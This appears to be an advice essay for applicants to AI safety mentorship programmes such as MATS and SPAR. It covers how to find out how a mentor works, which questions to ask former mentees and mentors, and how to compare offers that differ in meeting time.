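Among students of supervisors who trained at least ten people, those taught in the first third of the supervisor's career went on to train 29% more students than expected, while those taught in the last third trained 31% fewer. Malmgren and colleagues suggest that prolific supervisors may put less into each student as their careers go on. Alternatively, students who hope to train many people themselves may seek out such supervisors while the supervisors are early in their careers.

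Students whose supervisors trained fewer than three people went on to train 37% more people than expected, perhaps because these supervisors gave each student more support or attracted people with a talent for mentoring.

Applicants can't apply the result for prolific supervisors directly, because nobody knows early in a supervisor's career whether they will train ten or more students. But applicants can see whether a well-known supervisor is still building a group or has run a large one for decades. The mathematicians' records suggest that supervisors' earlier years were better for students, although Xing and colleagues found that chemists and neuroscientists with more senior mentors were slightly more likely to survive in academia.

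## How can an applicant find out how a mentor works before accepting?

The most reliable way to find out how a mentor works is to ask people who have already worked with them. The mentor can answer most of the remaining questions, and many MATS mentors publish how often they meet fellows and how quickly they reply. Surveys and career records are less useful for choosing between particular mentors because they describe mentors in general.

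### What to find out

In *Picking mentors for research programmes*, former MATS participant Raymond Douglas describes choosing a mentor as a trade-off between qualities, so applicants should first decide which ones they care about.

Applicants should ask about meetings, replies and comments on drafts, and also whether the mentor has assistants or will be working remotely. Remote mentors are harder to work with because every conversation takes a little more effort and open-ended discussion suffers. Mentees can also more easily hide a lack of progress from someone who never visits the office. Douglas's team wished they had realised sooner that they could treat their remote mentor as a collaborator rather than a boss who needed reports.

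Mentors also differ in temperament. Some praise often and others rarely, and infrequent praise bothers some mentees much more than others. Douglas didn't think any mentor would refuse to give an opinion, but some volunteer criticism while others may wait for the mentee to ask, so a mentee needs to know whether a mentor's silence means approval. In some streams, fellows also stayed late more often or felt more pressure to publish.

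Douglas advises applicants to form their own opinion of the mentor's research and of which subjects the mentor could help with. They should also consider whether the mentor has managed researchers before and whom the mentor could introduce them to. Introductions matter most to people who need specific expertise from senior researchers. Other applicants probably do overvalue connections and status, as the commenter thought. Douglas also mentions professional boundaries, since some mentors belong to a Berkeley social scene that fellows may join.

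Junior and senior mentors may offer different roles. Junior mentors may still be developing their own agendas, so collaborators are useful to them. Senior researchers with settled agendas may have more experiments in mind than people to run them, and little time to develop ideas with a beginner. They may therefore prefer people who will carry out a defined project or who need hardly any direction.

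In an earlier MATS stream, most of the fellows working with Ethan Perez of Anthropic would learn to carry out a project he had already defined, while people who had led at least two machine-learning projects might get more freedom, according to MATS's *Aligning Language Models*. The junior mentor who commented on Douglas's post wanted collaborators on existing projects or people who would start closely related ones, and warned that anyone hoping to develop ideas from scratch alone should probably look elsewhere.

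A defined project can be a good offer. Another commenter thought beginners overvalue ambitious projects and should welcome a mentor who suggests an easy one that teaches useful skills, such as replicating a paper and testing changes to the model's design. Someone else replied that new graduate students at top computer science departments tend to make the opposite mistake, but agreed that many early MATS participants had been too ambitious.

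### Whom to ask, and what

An applicant can ask former mentees whether the promised meetings happened. Douglas guesses that most would answer a short personal message that asks specific questions. Writing one takes little time compared with applying, which took one applicant 31 hours, according to *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*.

Mentors sometimes name their former mentees. Turner lists several on his website, with their later jobs and testimonials. The page is meant to attract applicants, so the testimonials are all warm, but they are still informative. One fellow describes working closely with Alex Cloud, who taught them to design experiments, run them and write them up. An applicant drawn by Turner's name would learn from this that Cloud might do much of the teaching. Applicants can find other former mentees in the author lists of a mentor's papers, though people whose projects failed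 won't appear there.

General questions such as "Was she a good mentor?" tend to get polite answers. University of New Hampshire's *Approaches for Selecting a Mentor* suggests asking whether mentees meet the mentor regularly and have a say in the direction of the research. For sensitive matters, NIH's *Evaluating Potential Mentors*, a list of questions for young medical researchers, recommends an indirect approach and attention to people's choice of words. An applicant might ask a former mentee:

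- How often did you meet last month, for how long, and how many meetings did the mentor cancel?
- What did the mentor's comments on your last draft look like?
- When you were stuck, how long did you wait for an answer, and who gave it?
- Who chose the project, and could you have changed it?
- What sort of person would not enjoy working with this mentor?

Mentors can say more about the coming months. One commenter on Douglas's post, who was also a mentor, guessed that many mentors don't volunteer such details but will share them if asked, especially once they have decided they want to work with someone. Useful questions include:

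- How many people will you be mentoring at the same time, counting other programmes?
- Will we meet alone or in a group?
- Will you be travelling or facing deadlines during the programme?
- Who helps when you are away, and has that person agreed to do it?
- What would you expect me to have finished by the halfway point?

An applicant can ask a mentor directly how many mentees they will have. SPAR lets mentors run as many projects as they like, provided they can give each one the time they promised. Rocket and colleagues report that in winter 2023–24, 20% of MATS mentors said taking another fellow would have reduced the time they spent on their existing ones.

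MATS applicants should contact former mentees before submitting their ranking of streams. Answers from an interview come too late to change the ranking, but they can still help an applicant decide whether to accept an offer. SPAR applicants who interview for several projects can ask each mentor the same questions and compare the answers.

A few mentors offer a longer trial. Neel Nanda, a well-known researcher who studies what happens inside AI models, had about 32 candidates do five weeks of online work before he chose fellows for summer 2026, according to *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025). Candidates learn far more from this than from an interview, but most may not get a place. In winter 2023–24, only 10 of the 30 people in his training phase went on to the main programme. Nanda has also worked with about 60 MATS fellows, so applicants have many people they can ask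 about his mentoring.

### What mentors publish about how they work

For the winter 2023–24 programme, each MATS mentor wrote a statement to help applicants judge whether the stream would suit them. A New York University team promised a weekly one-hour meeting for every project, detailed comments on drafts and occasional individual meetings, and said it typically answered messages within 48 hours. Applicants can check these claims with a former mentee.

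Recent descriptions show how much the arrangements vary. In MATS's *Autumn 2026*, one biosecurity mentor offered 30 minutes every Monday and Thursday, with replies within a day. The mentor offered strategic direction but expected fellows to do the technical work independently, adding, "I will not debug code". Another biosecurity mentor offered a weekly meeting of 30 to 60 minutes and also expected a postdoc or PhD student from the same group to give feedback roughly weekly. At the Alignment Research Center, a small non-profit that does mathematical work on neural networks, fellows would meet their mentor for at least an hour a week and often two or three.

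Some well-known mentors offer more time than that. MATS's *Transluce* lists more than two hours of individual meetings a week in Jacob Steinhardt's stream. Steinhardt runs Transluce, an AI research organisation. MATS's *TAIGR* gives the same figure for Stephen Casper, now an assistant professor at Harvard, who urged applicants to look for good supervisors when he was a PhD student. But Casper will be in Boston and most MATS fellows work in Berkeley or London, so much of that time would presumably be by video.

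Applicants should check whether a mentor's hours are individual or shared with a group. In MATS's *Summer 2026*, a theoretical stream offered each fellow an hour alone with the mentor and a two-hour group meeting every week. Arthur Conmy scheduled one hour a week in group meetings, but he also arranged extra calls fairly often and helped with obstacles between meetings. If four fellows split a group hour evenly, each gets 15 minutes, though they may also learn from one another's projects. Beginners would also want to know that Conmy told applicants he found it easier to steer a project than to teach someone from scratch to work fast.

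Published terms can change. *Apply for Alignment Mentorship from TurnTrout and Alex Cloud* told summer 2026 applicants that Turner and Cloud each met every fellow for about 45 minutes a week. Turner's website now lists only the weekly meeting with him. This cuts regular individual time from about 90 minutes a week to 45, so an applicant relying on the older text should ask which version applies.

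In some streams, applicants can't know who their mentor will be. The autumn 2026 Anthropic stream used one application for all its mentors. Fellows heard researchers pitch projects in the first week, had about a week to try some out and then submitted their preferences. The researcher who pitched a project became its primary mentor. Co-mentors joined some projects, and a few were as involved as the primary mentor. Applicants to such a stream should ask how often fellows get their first choice and, if they join, use the trial week to find out how the mentors work.

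### Comparing two offers

Suppose an applicant has two offers for a 12-week programme. Mentor A is famous and gives each mentee 30 minutes a week, or 6 hours in all. Mentor B is little known and gives 2 hours a week, or 24 hours in all. On guidance alone, A is the better choice only if an hour with A is worth more than four hours with B.

Now suppose A's group includes a co-mentor who gives the mentee 1.5 hours a week. That adds 18 hours, so both offers come to 24. If the co-mentor's hours are worth as much as B's, A's offer is better whenever A's own hours are worth more than B's. If the co-mentor is a beginner whose hours are worth half as much as B's, those 18 hours count as 9. A's 6 hours must make up the other 15, so each must be worth 2.5 of B's. So before accepting A's offer, the applicant should find out who the co-mentor is and whether they have agreed to those hours.

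The calculation assumes that every hour with a mentor is equally useful, which is unlikely. The first hour each week, when mentor and mentee decide what to try next, probably matters more than the second. If B's second hour each week is worth half as much as the first, B's 24 hours count as 18, and an hour with A needs to be worth only three of B's first hours.

The calculation also doesn't measure how good A's judgement is. A full-time fellow who avoids a two-week dead end saves 80 hours of work, so one good remark from A could be worth many ordinary meetings. But B might notice the same dead end sooner, because B and the fellow talk more often. Former mentees can help the applicant assess a mentor's judgement by describing a time when the mentor changed the mentee's mind about an experiment.

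The calculation also leaves out references, introductions and research fit. Hatemi and McDermott (2022) note in *Strategies for Picking the Right Adviser* that advisers also teach students the norms of their discipline and help them find jobs. A's name might help more with jobs, if A sees enough of the work to write a convincing reference. But someone who wants to learn to develop their own ideas may gain little from A's group if it only needs people to run experiments, however many hours A and the co-mentor give.

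The choice also depends on how much guidance the applicant needs. *Thoughts on Choosing a Research Mentor*, advice from the US National Institutes of Health, says that undergraduates and summer students often prefer mentors who guide them closely, while graduate students and postdocs may choose largely by the science and the publication record. An applicant who has already led a project could reasonably prefer A, even though a beginner would prefer B.

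### Working with a busy mentor

Someone who accepts A's offer can make better use of the 30 minutes by agreeing with the mentor at the start on how to share written updates. One mentor in MATS's summer 2026 programme spent the weekly meeting going through the fellow's research log and also found daily messages very useful. An update should give the latest result, the planned next step and any decision the mentor needs to make, so that the mentor can answer in a minute between meetings. One team of biosecurity mentors preferred to give longer feedback as comments on a shared document.

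Northern Illinois University's *Trainee Characteristics* lists keeping minutes of meetings as one of a trainee's duties. If a mentee sends the mentor three lines on what they decided in a meeting, the mentor can correct a misunderstanding before it wastes a week of work.

Two 15-minute calls may also be better than one 30-minute call, because the mentee never has to wait a whole week for an answer. One mentor in MATS's largest track strongly prefers several short meetings to one long one, except at the start of a project.

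Mentees should also ask for help they aren't getting. A fellow in winter 2023–24 would have liked more career advice, but admitted to not asking for much and was sure the mentor would gladly have given it.

A second adviser, such as a co-mentor, a postdoc or a more experienced mentee, can help with everyday problems. It is best to ask the mentor to suggest one before the programme starts. MATS fellows may want one as well as their research manager. The second adviser should know which decisions the mentor wants to make personally, or the mentee may get conflicting instructions.

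Fellows can get help from other researchers more easily if their project is quick to understand. One commenter on Douglas's post advised MATS fellows to make sure they can explain their project to any other fellow or mentor in about three minutes, including why it matters and what would count as success. Another objected that this is too strict for interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, where good projects often build on a lot of earlier theory. Fellows in that area may do better to look for a second adviser who already knows the theory.
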